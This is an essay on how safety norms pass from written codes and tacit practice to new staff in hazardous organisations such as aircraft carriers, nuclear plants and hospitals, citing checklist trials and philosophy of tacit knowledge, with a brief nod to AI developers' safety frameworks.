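# How safety norms are passed on in hazardous organisations: written codes, tacit practice and the case of AI developers

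## High-reliability organisations and how safety norms are passed on

A safety norm is a standard of conduct towards a hazard that members of a group expect of one another and hold one another to. Aircraft carriers, nuclear plants, railways and hospitals all depend on such norms. As experienced staff leave and new staff replace them, the norms have to reach people who had no part in forming them. New staff learn some of this from written texts, and much of it from training, watching colleagues at work, and a shared sense of what people in a dangerous job owe each other.

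A rule on US Navy aircraft carriers shows why organisations need both written codes and tacit practice. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987), based on observations at sea in the 1980s, reports that even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck has the authority and the duty to halt flight operations at once, without asking a superior, "under the proper circumstances". A new sailor can learn the rule in a minute, but learning which circumstances are proper takes much longer. Crews fuel aircraft with the engines running and move them around live bombs, so much of what looks alarming is routine. Newcomers have to learn from petty officers and shipmates when to halt operations. They also learn from how superiors treat sailors who do so. Superiors may criticise a sailor's judgement afterwards, but they do not punish him for being wrong, and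 they often congratulate him in public if he was right. If newcomers saw a shipmate punished for a false alarm, they would learn to hold back, even if the written rule stayed the same.

### Norms, codes and practice

The deck rule is a norm because shipmates would hold a sailor to it. A habit needs only repetition, and a norm can decay into one. Roberts retells an army story that she calls apocryphal in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, her later history of the Berkeley research. Shortly before the Second World War, an officer inspecting an artillery crew noticed that one man stood off to the side at every shot with his arm out and fist clenched. Nobody could explain why until a veteran of the previous war watched the drill and recognised that the man was standing as if to hold the horses. The crew no longer used horses, so the hazard was gone, but each new crew still learned the posture.

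Unlike a norm, a regulation gets its force from the authority that issues it, and it binds people whether or not they expect each other to follow it. Air traffic controllers work under a fixed rule that keeps aircraft five miles apart. The rule is also a norm if controllers would object to a colleague who let aircraft get closer. Values are vaguer than either regulations or norms. A sailor can sincerely believe that "safety comes first" and still not know whether to stop operations on the deck.

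A written code is any text that sets out how staff should handle a hazard, such as a rule, procedure, checklist, manual or code of conduct. An AI developer's safety framework is also a written code. It is a published document in which the company states which model capabilities would be dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. How the framework's norms are passed on matters because people who did not write it will have to apply it, often to cases its drafters did not foresee.

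Tacit practice consists of ways of working that competent members share and can demonstrate, but have not written down or cannot fully put into words. New staff often do not know that it exists. In *How novice and expert anaesthetists understand expertise in anaesthesia*, St.Pierre and Nyce (2020) compared nine trainees, with three to six months in the job, with nine experts at the same German university hospital. Several trainees assumed that the written standards were specific enough to cover every clinical contingency, and that following them would guarantee the patient's safety. The experts thought the standards left a good deal open, and said that a doctor sometimes had to set one aside for the patient's sake and be able to justify doing so.

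Some of the trainees struggled mainly with their supervising consultants' unwritten rules, which differed from one consultant to the next and could contradict the guidelines. The trainees mostly did what the consultant in the room wanted. Tacit practice can therefore pass on both sound clinical judgement and personal preference, and a doctor four months into the job has little means of telling them apart. The study is small, and the interviewer was a senior colleague who supervised the trainees and coded the answers alone. Being interviewed by a supervisor may have made the trainees more guarded, but if so, they had reason to play down their departures from the guidelines rather than invent them.

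A norm is transmitted when it comes to guide people who were not there when it was formed. Demonstration alone is not enough. *Learning Between the Lines* (Chin, Ingerman and colleagues, 2026) analysed interviews with 29 anaesthetists in Sweden and England to study the "implicit curriculum", the unspoken expectations and values that learners meet in clinical work. One anaesthetist in Sweden described planning an anaesthetic one way, only for the specialist to arrive and demand another without giving a reason, sometimes with the patient already in theatre. The anaesthetist found this disruptive and learned nothing from it, so any good reason the specialist had was not passed on.

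### Where "safety culture" came from

Engineers and regulators had their own name, "safety culture", for what written procedures seemed to lack. The term first appeared in *Post-Accident Review Meeting* (1986), a report by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), the expert panel of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). INSAG wrote it after a five-day IAEA review meeting in Vienna in August 1986, four months after the reactor accident at Chernobyl, and the agency's director general circulated it.

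INSAG based its report on the official Soviet account, which the scientist Valery Legasov had presented in Vienna. According to the trade journal Nuclear Engineering International, Legasov and INSAG held that only flagrant violations of the safety rules could have turned the reactor's design weaknesses into a disaster. The term "safety culture" was therefore introduced alongside an explanation that mainly blamed operators for breaking written rules. A Soviet state commission reassessed the causes in 1991, and INSAG updated its findings in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), though the IAEA notes that INSAG stood by its general conclusions.

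By then the phrase "safety culture" had spread well beyond Chernobyl, but nobody had defined it precisely. INSAG tried to do so in its fourth report, *Safety Culture* (INSAG-4, IAEA, 1991), which described it as the set of characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensures that nuclear safety issues receive, as an overriding priority, "the attention warranted by their significance". Under this definition, management supplies a framework of policies, clear responsibilities, resources and reviews, and staff at every level must respond to it by questioning what they are about to do, working carefully and telling others what they find.

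INSAG made an early official statement that newcomers need to learn both the rules and the reasons for them. The panel wrote that good practices are not enough "if applied mechanically", and that people must carry out their duties with alertness, knowledge, judgement and a sense of accountability. It said training should therefore cover the procedures, which staff must follow rigorously, and also make sure that staff understand why their duties matter and what their mistakes could cause. Otherwise, INSAG warned, they may take wrong actions because they do not grasp the risk.

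INSAG-4 is weaker as evidence because it gives the considered opinion of senior nuclear experts and does not compare plants that followed its advice with plants that did not. It is written in the present tense throughout, as if every plant already worked this way, but explains that it is describing the circumstances it is meant to promote. It anticipates that operators will answer "But this is what we do already", and includes an appendix of questions for self-examination. Its definition of safety culture did not settle the matter for other industries. *What is safety culture?*, from the British rail safety body RSSB, still finds no universal definition, and lists "The way we do things around here", a phrase the Confederation of British Industry used in 1990, among the candidates.

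Edgar Schein, an American organisational psychologist, gave a stricter account of culture in general, which is more useful for explaining how norms are passed on. The psychologists Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe condensed it into six properties, which the National Academies' *Safety Culture* (2024), a chapter of a study of commercial aviation, reproduces. On this account, culture consists of shared basic assumptions that a group invented, discovered or developed as it learned to cope with its external and internal problems. The assumptions worked well enough for the group to consider them valid, so members can teach them to newcomers as the correct way to perceive, think and feel about those problems.

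Schein's definition requires a group to teach its assumptions to new members. A plant with five veteran engineers who are scrupulous about safety has a safety culture in his sense only if the people who replace them learn to see the plant in the same way. The definition doesn't require the assumptions to be sound. Veterans can also teach newcomers that a certain shortcut is harmless, if that assumption has worked well enough so far.

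Schein also distinguished three levels of culture:

- artifacts, which are the visible signs, such as dress, office layout and who gets promoted;
- espoused beliefs and values, which include mission statements and written policies;
- shared assumptions, which members take so much for granted that they can hardly state them.

Written codes belong mostly to the middle level. Weick and Sutcliffe add that artifacts are the easiest to change and assumptions the hardest, so a company can rewrite its policy in a month without changing what its staff take for granted. Assumptions are also hard to measure. The US Federal Aviation Administration's safety office surveyed its own employees in 2022 and 2023, with response rates of 30 and 37 per cent. The National Academies committee that reviewed the exercise cautioned that such surveys capture culture only at the surface and at one moment, and are most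 useful for starting conversations.

### Normal accidents and the Berkeley project

By the time nuclear experts were asking how to make staff more careful, the sociologist Charles Perrow had already argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that care alone could not prevent every accident. Some hazardous systems are complex, meaning that their parts interact in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. Some are tightly coupled, meaning that each step follows quickly on the last, leaving little time to think. In a system that is both, small faults will now and then combine, and the trouble will spread faster than anyone can understand it. Perrow called such accidents normal because the potential for them lies in the system's design, not because they are frequent.

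Perrow also argued that tight coupling calls for central control and prompt obedience, since there is no time for debate, while complexity calls for discretion on the spot, since nobody at the centre can foresee every combination of events. He doubted that one organisation could have both. If he was right, even an organisation that passed on its safety norms perfectly would have some accidents that no training could prevent.

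The Berkeley researchers Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin began their work in the mid-1980s, and Weick, then at the University of Texas, soon joined them. Like Perrow, they had catastrophes in mind, among them the collapse of the Hyatt Regency hotel walkways in 1981 and the gas leak at Bhopal in 1984, but they studied organisations that seemed likely to fail and had not. They started with a one-day workshop aboard the carrier USS *Carl Vinson*, where managers from the different organisations found that they faced much the same challenges. The researchers used several names for the project before settling on "high reliability".

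Their cases were Navy aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system, and Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility. The 1987 article identifies the utility case as the management of the company's electricity grid, whereas Roberts's history identifies it as the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. The team relied on intensive case studies because they had decided early that formal interviews and questionnaires were of little use when researchers did not yet know what to ask. The carriers train continually while much of the crew turns over. The team also found a partial answer to Perrow's dilemma on the carriers, where decisions followed the hierarchy in routine periods and moved to whoever had the expertise when the pace of operations rose.

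A high-reliability organisation is usually defined as one that runs a hazardous, complex operation with far fewer serious accidents than its hazards would suggest. In 1993 Rochlin proposed criteria based instead on the demands an organisation faces. It must stay reliable or lose permission to operate, and it must also perform at a high level. It cannot easily trade a little safety for a little more output. It has to manage complex technology in real time, and others will quickly notice and criticise any lapse. It is also reluctant to let people learn its main tasks by trial and error, because it fears that the first error could be disastrous. Newcomers therefore have to learn the norms from other people, whereas staff in most jobs can learn many of them by breaking them.

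### The choice of cases

The main weakness of this literature is that researchers chose their cases by the outcome they wanted to explain. Roberts concedes that most high-reliability research still does this. If every reliable organisation in a sample trains its staff continually and encourages juniors to speak up, those practices might prevent accidents, or they might be common to all large organisations with dangerous equipment, whether or not they have had disasters. Researchers cannot tell which is true without also studying organisations that had disasters.

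Safety is hard to measure when accidents are rare. Rochlin and colleagues estimated that about one in a million settings of a carrier's arresting gear, the cables that stop a landing aircraft, was seriously wrong. They based this partly on experienced sailors' recollection of six or seven such errors across the fleet in twenty years. If the memories are right, the record is impressive, but it does not refute Perrow, whose theory allows for long periods without accidents.

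Another problem is that the team studied only part of a larger organisation. Flight operations are one part of a ship that also has to navigate, handle weapons and house about six thousand people, and the ship is one part of a navy. Roberts grants that the team may have solved the wrong problem by examining only a piece of it. The researchers also knew little about the history of the organisations they studied, all of which had taken many years to reach the performance observed. This is a serious gap for anyone interested in how norms are passed on, because a study of the present can show that a norm is in force without showing how it got there or how many others failed to survive.

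Whether an organisation counts as reliable can depend on which part of it is studied, as Pacific Gas and Electric shows. The company was one of the Berkeley project's three examples of reliable operation, but Roberts also lists it among organisations that failed to operate reliably, because of the explosion of its gas pipeline at San Bruno. Good practice in handling hazards among its grid controllers or reactor operators did not guarantee good practice elsewhere in the company.

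## What written safety codes do, and the trials that tested them

Written codes vary in how much they leave for the reader to work out. A learner driver can obey "keep to the left" on the first day, but needs long practice to obey "drive safely". How well a code passes a norm on to new staff therefore depends partly on how specific its rules are.

### Goals, processes and actions

In 1998 the safety scientists Andrew Hale and Paul Swuste sorted rules by how much freedom they leave to the people who must follow them. Hale, Borys and Adams, in *Safety regulation*, a later paper on the burden of workplace law, give examples of each kind:

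- A goal rule states a result and leaves the means open. The result may be vague, as in "drive safely", or measurable, as in a limit of 200 tons on the mercury a factory may release in a year.
- A process rule states how to reach a decision without stating the decision. An employer might have to assess the risks of every new task before work starts, and remove or control any that the assessment finds.
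- An action rule fixes the behaviour itself, or a physical state that anyone can check. Everyone on a construction site must wear an approved hard hat, for example.

Even the hard-hat rule leaves some questions open, such as whether it covers visitors or the site office. A vague goal leaves far more open, because the reader must decide what "safely" means and how to meet the goal.

Hale and colleagues point out that if the regulator does not decide what action to take, the company must, and if the company does not, the worker facing the hazard must do so on the spot. Deciding on the spot takes time, motivation, competence and authority, and new staff are usually short of at least the last two. They can learn from a goal rule what standard their colleagues expect, but they have to learn how to meet it from another person.

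Action rules also have drawbacks. Each one applies to few situations, so a company needs many of them, and the more precise they are, the more often they do not fit the situation or are even dangerous. They suit emergencies, when there is little time to think, and work in which many people must predict each other's behaviour. But Hale and colleagues expect a company under a large set of imposed action rules to concentrate on compliance and become less willing to pay for experts who could handle an unusual risk. Small firms often prefer such rules anyway, because they lack the staff to interpret goals.

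These claims are mostly postulates that the three drew from earlier literature. The Mercatus Center, an American research centre, commissioned the paper as part of a debate about reducing regulation. The three acknowledge that few studies compare good and bad regulation. One study they cite, on electric utilities, found that flexible environmental rules helped productivity and inflexible ones harmed it, but this is not evidence about accidents.

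### Rules as limits and rules as resources

Safety researchers also disagree about what people are doing when they follow a rule. Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, described two models that organisations use, often without stating them. On one model, a procedure is the best thought-out way to do a job, and therefore the safest. Applying it is a simple matter of taking the step it prescribes for each situation. On this model, managers can improve safety by teaching the procedures and making sure staff follow them. Hale and Borys (2013), in *Working to rule or working safely?*, describe this as a top-down view, which treats rules as fixed limits on operators' choices.

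In Dekker's other model, a procedure is a resource that skilled people use together with their own reading of the situation. A procedure cannot specify every circumstance in which it will apply, so safety depends on people's skill in judging when and how to adapt it. Hale and Borys describe a similar, bottom-up view, in which operators are experts and much of their competence lies in fitting rules to varied conditions. The German trainee anaesthetists who thought the written standards covered every contingency held something like Dekker's first model, while their senior colleagues held something like the second.

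Supporters of strict compliance can cite a 1987 study for an aircraft manufacturer, which identified pilots' departures from basic procedure as a primary factor in almost 100 accidents. Dekker objects that safe operations may contain just as many departures, so finding them before accidents proves little. The objection is sound, but it also weakens his own example of aircraft carriers. He cites them as safe organisations that do much of their work without written procedures, but unsafe organisations may work that way too.

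His other evidence is more direct. When staff "work to rule" in a labour dispute, following every procedure exactly, the job often does not get done. In 1949 a wildfire at Mann Gulch in Montana killed firefighters who followed their organisation's instruction to carry their tools everywhere. Such cases show that a rule can be impractical or fatal in some conditions, but not how often this happens.

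Dekker concluded that staff who meet a surprise are in a double bind. Others may blame them for inflexibility if they keep to a procedure that no longer fits, or for breaking the rules if they adapt it and the adaptation fails. His example is the Swissair airliner that crashed near Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1998, killing all 229 people on board. After the crew found smoke in the cockpit, the co-pilot wanted to descend quickly and dump fuel early so that the aircraft would be light enough to land. The captain told him not to descend too fast, and insisted on working through the checklists for smoke and fire. The aircraft then became uncontrollable. Canada's Transportation Safety Board concluded in its 2003 report that the crew could not have reached Halifax in time from any point after they first noticed the smell. The crash therefore illustrates the dilemma well but does not show that setting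 the checklist aside would have saved anyone.

*The fog of work*, by Hartley, Dainty and colleagues, summarises the practical strengths of both views from the earlier literature. Fixed rules are good for novices, and for the few "golden rules" that nobody may break because the consequences would be extreme. They work badly in anomalous situations, and they can leave workers feeling powerless and managers looking for someone to blame. Treating rules as resources suits the ambiguity of real work, but the resulting practice is hard to audit and hard for novices to learn from. A company that relies on experts to adapt its rules still needs a way to develop new experts.

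In practice workers seem to combine the two. Hartley and colleagues held thirty interviews or focus groups in each of three industries, healthcare, construction and logistics, and an ethnographer spent 25 days in each organisation. Delivery drivers, for example, had formal training in lifting, but whether they asked for help with a heavy object also depended on how close and how busy their colleagues were. Fixed rules were more common where conditions were controlled, and experts had more room to develop their own methods where conditions changed. Hale and Borys likewise recommend joining the two views. They propose, as an idea to be tested in the field, that the people who follow a rule help write it and then review it regularly with their supervisors and, through them, with technical, safety and legal experts.

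### What a code adds to practice

Competent staff can keep up a safe practice without writing it down. A text gives them four further advantages, each with its own limits.

A code can preserve lessons from accidents that nobody on the present staff remembers. After a serious accident, investigators commonly find a gap in the existing rules, and regulators or managers write a new rule to close it, so that later staff can avoid the error without having to see it happen. But people may keep following a rule after everyone has forgotten the reason for it, as with the artilleryman holding horses that were no longer there. Accidents can also lead to more rules than anyone can learn. After American fighters mistakenly shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, military headquarters in Europe issued new rules in documents several inches thick. Dekker calls this reaction common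 but not typically satisfactory.

Staff can also use a code to settle a decision before they are under pressure. An operating team that has already agreed to count its sponges before every patient leaves does not have to debate it at the end of a long day. A rule written in advance can set out how much risk the organisation accepts and protect workers from demands to do more and riskier work. This protection depends on whether the people who wrote the rule foresaw the situation.

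A code may also give a junior person grounds to object, because it is easier to tell a senior colleague that he has missed a required step than that his judgement is poor. In focus groups that Weber and colleagues reported in 2018, workers said they could cite a procedure or a stop-work policy as the reason for halting a job. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) reports a three-month study of what crews at a water utility did in practice, in which a researcher went out with six repair crews, ten operators in all.

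The crews often stopped work, usually by handing the job to a better-equipped crew, and they saw this as the best way to finish it. Written procedures sometimes made them consider stopping but seldom led them to stop. Crews that could not comply with a procedure at a site saw no safety gain in handing over the job, because the next crew would probably have the same trouble. The study covers few people in one company, and most of these decisions did not involve a junior standing up to a superior. It suggests that the right to stop is of limited use when workers have no better way to get the job done. Havinga and colleagues also note that a stop-work policy often makes stopping a duty, which managers can later use to hold a worker responsible for an accident.

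Finally, a written code makes departures easier to see. An inspector can tell at once whether a machine has its guard in place, before anyone is hurt. If the norm exists only in practice, the inspector first has to learn the practice. Written rules also make it easier to blame people. Hale, Heijer and Koornneef (2003) observe that investigators commonly begin by checking whether anyone broke a rule, and that a breach gives them an initial case for assigning liability. Inspection may also encourage a show of compliance while the inspector is present, and it favours what is easiest to count.

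### The surgical checklist in eight hospitals

The best-known evidence that a short text can save lives comes from surgery. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (2009), Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tested a 19-item checklist they based on World Health Organization guidelines. The surgical team stops to confirm the items aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room.

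Several items are action rules, such as marking the site of the operation and giving any preventive antibiotics within the hour before the incision. Others are closer to process rules. The surgeon must review the critical steps with the team, but the list does not specify them. Everyone also gives their name and role, which may make it easier for a nurse to speak up later.

The study covered eight hospitals, in Toronto, New Delhi, Amman, Auckland, Manila, London, Seattle and the Tanzanian town of Ifakara. Between October 2007 and September 2008, it followed 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 afterwards. They were consecutive patients aged 16 or over, having operations other than heart surgery, from one to four operating rooms in each hospital. The share who suffered a major complication in hospital within 30 days fell from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent, and the share who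 died fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent. Complications fell in all eight hospitals, but the fall was statistically significant on its own in only three. In the four hospitals in high-income countries, deaths fell from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, which could have been chance.

The researchers also recorded whether staff had carried out six safety measures, including the antibiotics, a sponge count and a spoken check of the patient's identity. Across all the hospitals, the share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2 to 56.7 per cent. The results for individual hospitals, which Haynes and colleagues identify only by number, are harder to interpret:

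| Hospital | Country income | Patients given all six measures, before and after | Patients with complications, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | 94.1% → 94.2% | 11.6% → 7.0% |
| 2 | High | 3.6% → 55.3% | 7.8% → 6.3% |
| 3 | High | 30.8% → 51.0% | 13.5% → 9.7% |
| 4 | High | 67.1% → 63.7% | 7.5% → 5.5% |
| 5 | Low or middle | 0.0% → 0.0% | 21.4% → 5.5% |
| 6 | Low or middle | 1.4% → 18.1% | 10.1% → 9.7% |
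| 7 | Low or middle | 46.7% → 92.1% | 12.4% → 8.0% |
| 8 | Low or middle | 0.0% → 51.7% | 6.1% → 3.6% |

Hospital 1 was already carrying out nearly all the measures, yet its complications fell by more than a third. Either chance played a part, or something changed that the six measures did not capture. This could have been the use of introductions and briefings, which the checklist also required but the researchers could not measure. At Hospital 5, almost no patients were recorded as receiving all six measures, because staff almost never recorded a proper airway assessment. But the share of its patients who received antibiotics correctly rose from 29.8 to 96.2 per cent, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 per cent, so a single action rule may have produced most of the benefit there. The overall fall in complications and deaths remained significant when the researchers removed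 any one hospital from the analysis, so Hospital 5 does not account for the whole result.

The hospitals also received much more than the checklist. At each one, a local investigator led the project with the administration's support. The researchers told the local teams where their existing practice was deficient, sent them a training video, held a teleconference and visited every site. Local teams then taught staff through lectures, written materials or direct guidance. Three hospitals changed their systems so that patients received antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the ward, where delays were common. Haynes and colleagues set out to test the checklist together with "the associated culture changes it signified", and did not claim to have separated their effects.

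The study had no control group. The researchers thought that using the checklist in some of a hospital's operating rooms would influence the others, so they compared each hospital with its own past. This meant that complications might have been falling anyway. Haynes and colleagues replied that a background trend was unlikely to produce such a large change in under a year, and that a large American surgical database had shown no substantial change during 2007. This is a reasonable argument for Seattle, but the American data are weaker evidence for Amman or Ifakara. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew they were part of a study. The results were much the same whether or not an observer was in the room, which partly addresses this concern, though unobserved teams also knew about the study.

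### The checklist across Ontario

A much larger study found almost no effect. Ontario had made hospitals report publicly on their use of a surgical checklist, and nearly all adopted one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) used administrative health records to compare operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist. There were about 109,000 operations before and 106,000 after. After adjustment for differences between patients, the risk of death within 30 days or in hospital went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, and the risk of complications from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant.

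The Ontario figures are compatible with a reduction of up to about a fifth in the odds of death, which would be a worthwhile benefit. For complications, they are compatible with a reduction of at most about a tenth, well short of the 36 per cent in the eight hospitals. Ontario's patients started from a lower death rate than those in the earlier study, and administrative records miss some complications that a trained observer following each patient would catch.

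The most common reply is that Ontario's surgeons did not really use the checklist. The patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape argued this in an editorial published alongside the study. The hospitals themselves reported the very high compliance rates, and a team can tick a box without stopping to talk. Three months also gave staff little time to get used to the new routine. Leape may be right, but if so, Ontario's experience still suggests that making a text mandatory may not change behaviour. The policy made it much easier to see whether a hospital claimed to use the checklist than whether a nurse in the operating room felt able to interrupt.

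### The Michigan programme and the English attempt to repeat it

Intensive-care staff often insert a catheter into one of a patient's large veins to give drugs or take measurements. Bacteria can enter the blood along the catheter and cause infections, which are sometimes fatal. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost et al., 2006) reports on 103 intensive-care units in Michigan that tried to prevent these infections. The programme promoted five practices: washing hands, covering the patient and staff with full sterile barriers, cleaning the skin with chlorhexidine, avoiding the vein in the groin where possible, and removing catheters the patient no longer needed.

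The median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 days of catheter use to zero within three months. The mean fell from 7.7 to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months, so this study gives better evidence of lasting change than the surgical studies. But it also lacked a control group, and part of the fall may reflect a wider decline in infections.

In *Explaining Michigan*, Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues (2011) used the programme's records and the recollections of people who had run or evaluated it to look for causes other than the checklist, which newspapers and health officials tended to credit. They argued that units joined partly because others were joining, and that a close network of doctors and nurses then put pressure on those who lagged. The programme's leaders presented infections as a problem that units could solve, although many staff had regarded them as an unavoidable part of intensive care.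 Each unit received regular figures on its infections. The programme's tone was friendly, but it was backed by firm sanctions, and nurses were allowed to stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in an emergency.

On this account, the checklist was one of several causes. A nurse with a list of five steps can identify exactly what a doctor has left out, but her objection works only if the unit's leaders will support her. *The NASSS framework for ex post theorisation of technology-supported change in healthcare*, a later methodological paper, endorses this reading and dismisses the "simple checklist" account as a myth. Still, Dixon-Woods and colleagues developed their theory after the success was known, and two of them had helped to lead the programme. People who have run a successful project may overestimate the importance of what they did, so the theory needed a test in which others tried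 to repeat the result.

England's *Matching Michigan* programme ran from 2009 to 2011 in more than 200 intensive-care units, and combined the technical practices with efforts to change behaviour. In the programme's results, which Bion and colleagues published in 2013, the infection rate in adult units fell by 60 per cent, from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days. But units joined in stages, and rates did not fall any faster after staff received the training. Infections that patients had picked up before reaching intensive care were also falling at the time. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, a report on later national surveillance, notes that units varied substantially in how they detected, diagnosed and reported infections.

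In *Explaining Matching Michigan*, Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013) interviewed 98 staff and observed 19 units, 17 of which had taken part, to find out why the programme had added so little. They judged that it had had little impact in 11 of those 17. Many English units had already been through national campaigns against infection, and units outside the programme used similar sets of recommended practices. Staff often saw *Matching Michigan* as another government initiative, whereas staff in Michigan had felt that their programme was a movement of their own profession.

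This supports the earlier explanation, since the English programme had the technical advice without the same social pressure. Another possibility is that infections were falling across much of the developed world and Michigan's leaders received credit for the trend. Researchers in England could detect such a trend because units there joined the programme at different times. The written advice may also have worked in England before the programme arrived. If earlier campaigns had already persuaded most units to clean the skin and use sterile barriers, repeating the advice would add little, even though the practices themselves prevented infections.

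### A code of ethics for software developers

Professional codes of ethics contain more goals than clinical checklists, which consist largely of observable steps, and the effect of such codes is harder to detect. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports an experiment on the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society in computing. The researchers gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short descriptions of ethical problems at work. Some participants were explicitly told to consider the ACM code, and a control group was not. The researchers observed no effect of the code on the participants' decisions.

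The comparison is cleaner than in the hospital studies. Both groups faced the same problems at the same time and only one was told to use the code, so a background trend could not have produced the result. But reading a code once, alone, and then answering questions about imaginary colleagues leaves out most of what a code might do at work. Nobody had to challenge a manager, face an audit or make a decision as a deadline approached. The participants may also have already known the code's general principles, so that reading it taught them nothing new. With 168 participants in total, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

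The experiment undermines the idea that a company can change decisions simply by reminding staff of a set of principles. A developer who agrees that software should avoid harm may still not know whether a particular feature is harmful enough that they should refuse to build it. Every rule leaves some questions about how to apply it, and a general principle leaves more than most rules do.

### When the effect does not travel with the text

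Ontario adopted the surgical checklist without the large benefit seen in the eight hospitals, and England adopted the Michigan practices without a clear effect from the programme. These results could be taken to mean that texts do nothing, since if the words had caused the original improvements, they should have had the same effect in Ontario and England.

The argument counts against the claim that a text is enough by itself. It does not show that the text contributes nothing, because a cause may need other conditions before it has any effect. For example, a trial in which most patients never took the drug would reveal little about the drug. Leape's reply about Ontario uses the same reasoning. The comparison is limited because a safety code, unlike a drug, is supposed to change what people do, so the people who write it share responsibility if staff ignore it.

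To isolate the effect of the written list, researchers would need to compare hospitals given the whole package with hospitals given only the training, leadership and feedback on results. None of these hospital studies did that. The closest evidence comes from hospital 5, where correctly timed antibiotics, one of the written steps, became much more common as wound infections fell. But hospital 5 was also given a project leader and visits from outside at the same time as the list.

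The studies were also too short to test whether the norms would pass to new staff. Haynes and colleagues started collecting data again in the first week of checklist use and aimed to finish each phase within three months, so most of the staff they observed had been present when the checklist was introduced. They called for further research on how long the effect would last. The Michigan figures cover a year and a half, long enough to show that enthusiasm did not fade at once, but throughout that time the units had data on their infection rates and the programme's leaders to keep them going. To test transmission, researchers would have to return after most of the people present at the start had left, and see whether a nurse who joined later would still stop a doctor who skipped a step.

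## Tacit knowledge and why a rule cannot contain its own application

A nurse who joins a hospital that uses a surgical checklist can learn its 19 items in an afternoon. She needs longer to learn to tell whether a surgeon's "yes" means that he has checked or that he wants to move on. Philosophers call this kind of competence tacit knowledge, and some have argued that no list, however long, could replace it.

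The physical chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the term "tacit knowledge" in the 1950s and later summed up the idea as "We can know more than we can tell." People recognise a face or ride a bicycle without being able to explain how they do it. The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle had already drawn a related distinction, most famously in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something. He attacked what he called the "intellectualist legend", the view that knowing how amounts to knowing facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* includes his complaint that no set of truths would turn a stupid player into a clever one. Ryle added that a teacher can impart a truth suddenly but can only instil a procedure gradually.

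Polanyi describes skilled people who cannot explain their skill, while Ryle describes a player who could recite every relevant fact and still play badly. A plant may employ both a veteran who distrusts a certain pump but cannot say why, and a graduate who knows the pump's manual but notices nothing wrong with the pump.

### Untold, bodily and collective knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins thinks that the single label hides important differences. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of his book on the subject, defends a division into three kinds:

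- Relational tacit knowledge is what people could tell others but have not. They may be keeping a secret, or they may not realise what the other person needs to know. An operator might never mention that a gauge reads high in cold weather, because everyone on his shift knows it.
- Somatic tacit knowledge lies in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. Collins believes that people could in principle describe it, though a learner who read the description would still have to practise.
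- Collective tacit knowledge depends on taking part in the life of a group. Collins's example is a master baker. Machines can do much of the baker's work, but they cannot judge how far the finished product may depart from the ideal, because that standard belongs to the society the baker lives in.

Collins sees no way to put collective tacit knowledge into words, though he allows that a future theory of social life might provide one. The three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together, and they feel the same to a learner because each requires contact with someone who already has the knowledge. Managers may therefore assume that a skill cannot be described when nobody has tried.

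In *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, Turner (2013) objects that Collins confuses the collective with the social. In Turner's view, Collins's evidence concerns only how people interact, which does not show that a group has knowledge beyond what its members have. The dispute matters to social theory but makes little difference to someone joining a flight-deck crew. On either account, newcomers learn by dealing with crew members how much danger the crew accepts.

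### The regress argument

Collins's division is about what people have left unwritten. Ryle had an argument that something must always be left over, however much they write. He observed that thinking about a proposition is itself something people can do intelligently or stupidly. If every intelligent act needed an earlier intelligent act of thinking, nobody could ever begin. Applied to rules, the argument runs as follows:

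1. To apply a rule, a person must judge that the present case falls under it.
2. People can make this judgement well or badly.
3. Suppose that making it well always consists in applying a further rule, which sets out the cases that fall under the first.
4. By step 1, applying the further rule takes another judgement, and by step 3 that judgement needs another rule.
5. The series never ends, so nobody could ever apply a rule well.
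6. People do apply rules well. The supposition in step 3 is therefore false, and at some point people judge correctly without following a rule.

A sailor who must halt flight operations "under the proper circumstances" has to judge which circumstances are proper. The navy could add that a fuel leak near a running engine is one, but the sailor would still have to decide whether a wet patch is fuel, whether it comes from a leak or from spillage during normal fuelling, and whether the engine is near enough to matter. Defining "near" as ten metres would help, but someone would still have to judge the distance on a crowded deck at night.

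Ryle reached the same conclusion by adapting a story by Lewis Carroll. A student understands the premises and conclusion of an argument but does not see that the conclusion follows. His teacher adds that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The student accepts this but still does not see that the conclusion follows, and adding more statements of this kind does not help. Ryle concluded that people show they know a rule by following it, and that reciting it is not enough. The philosopher Jason Stanley has replied that a student who really understood the word "if" would be disposed to draw the conclusion. This reply relies on a disputed theory of meaning, and it also makes understanding a sentence partly a matter of what a person is ready to do.

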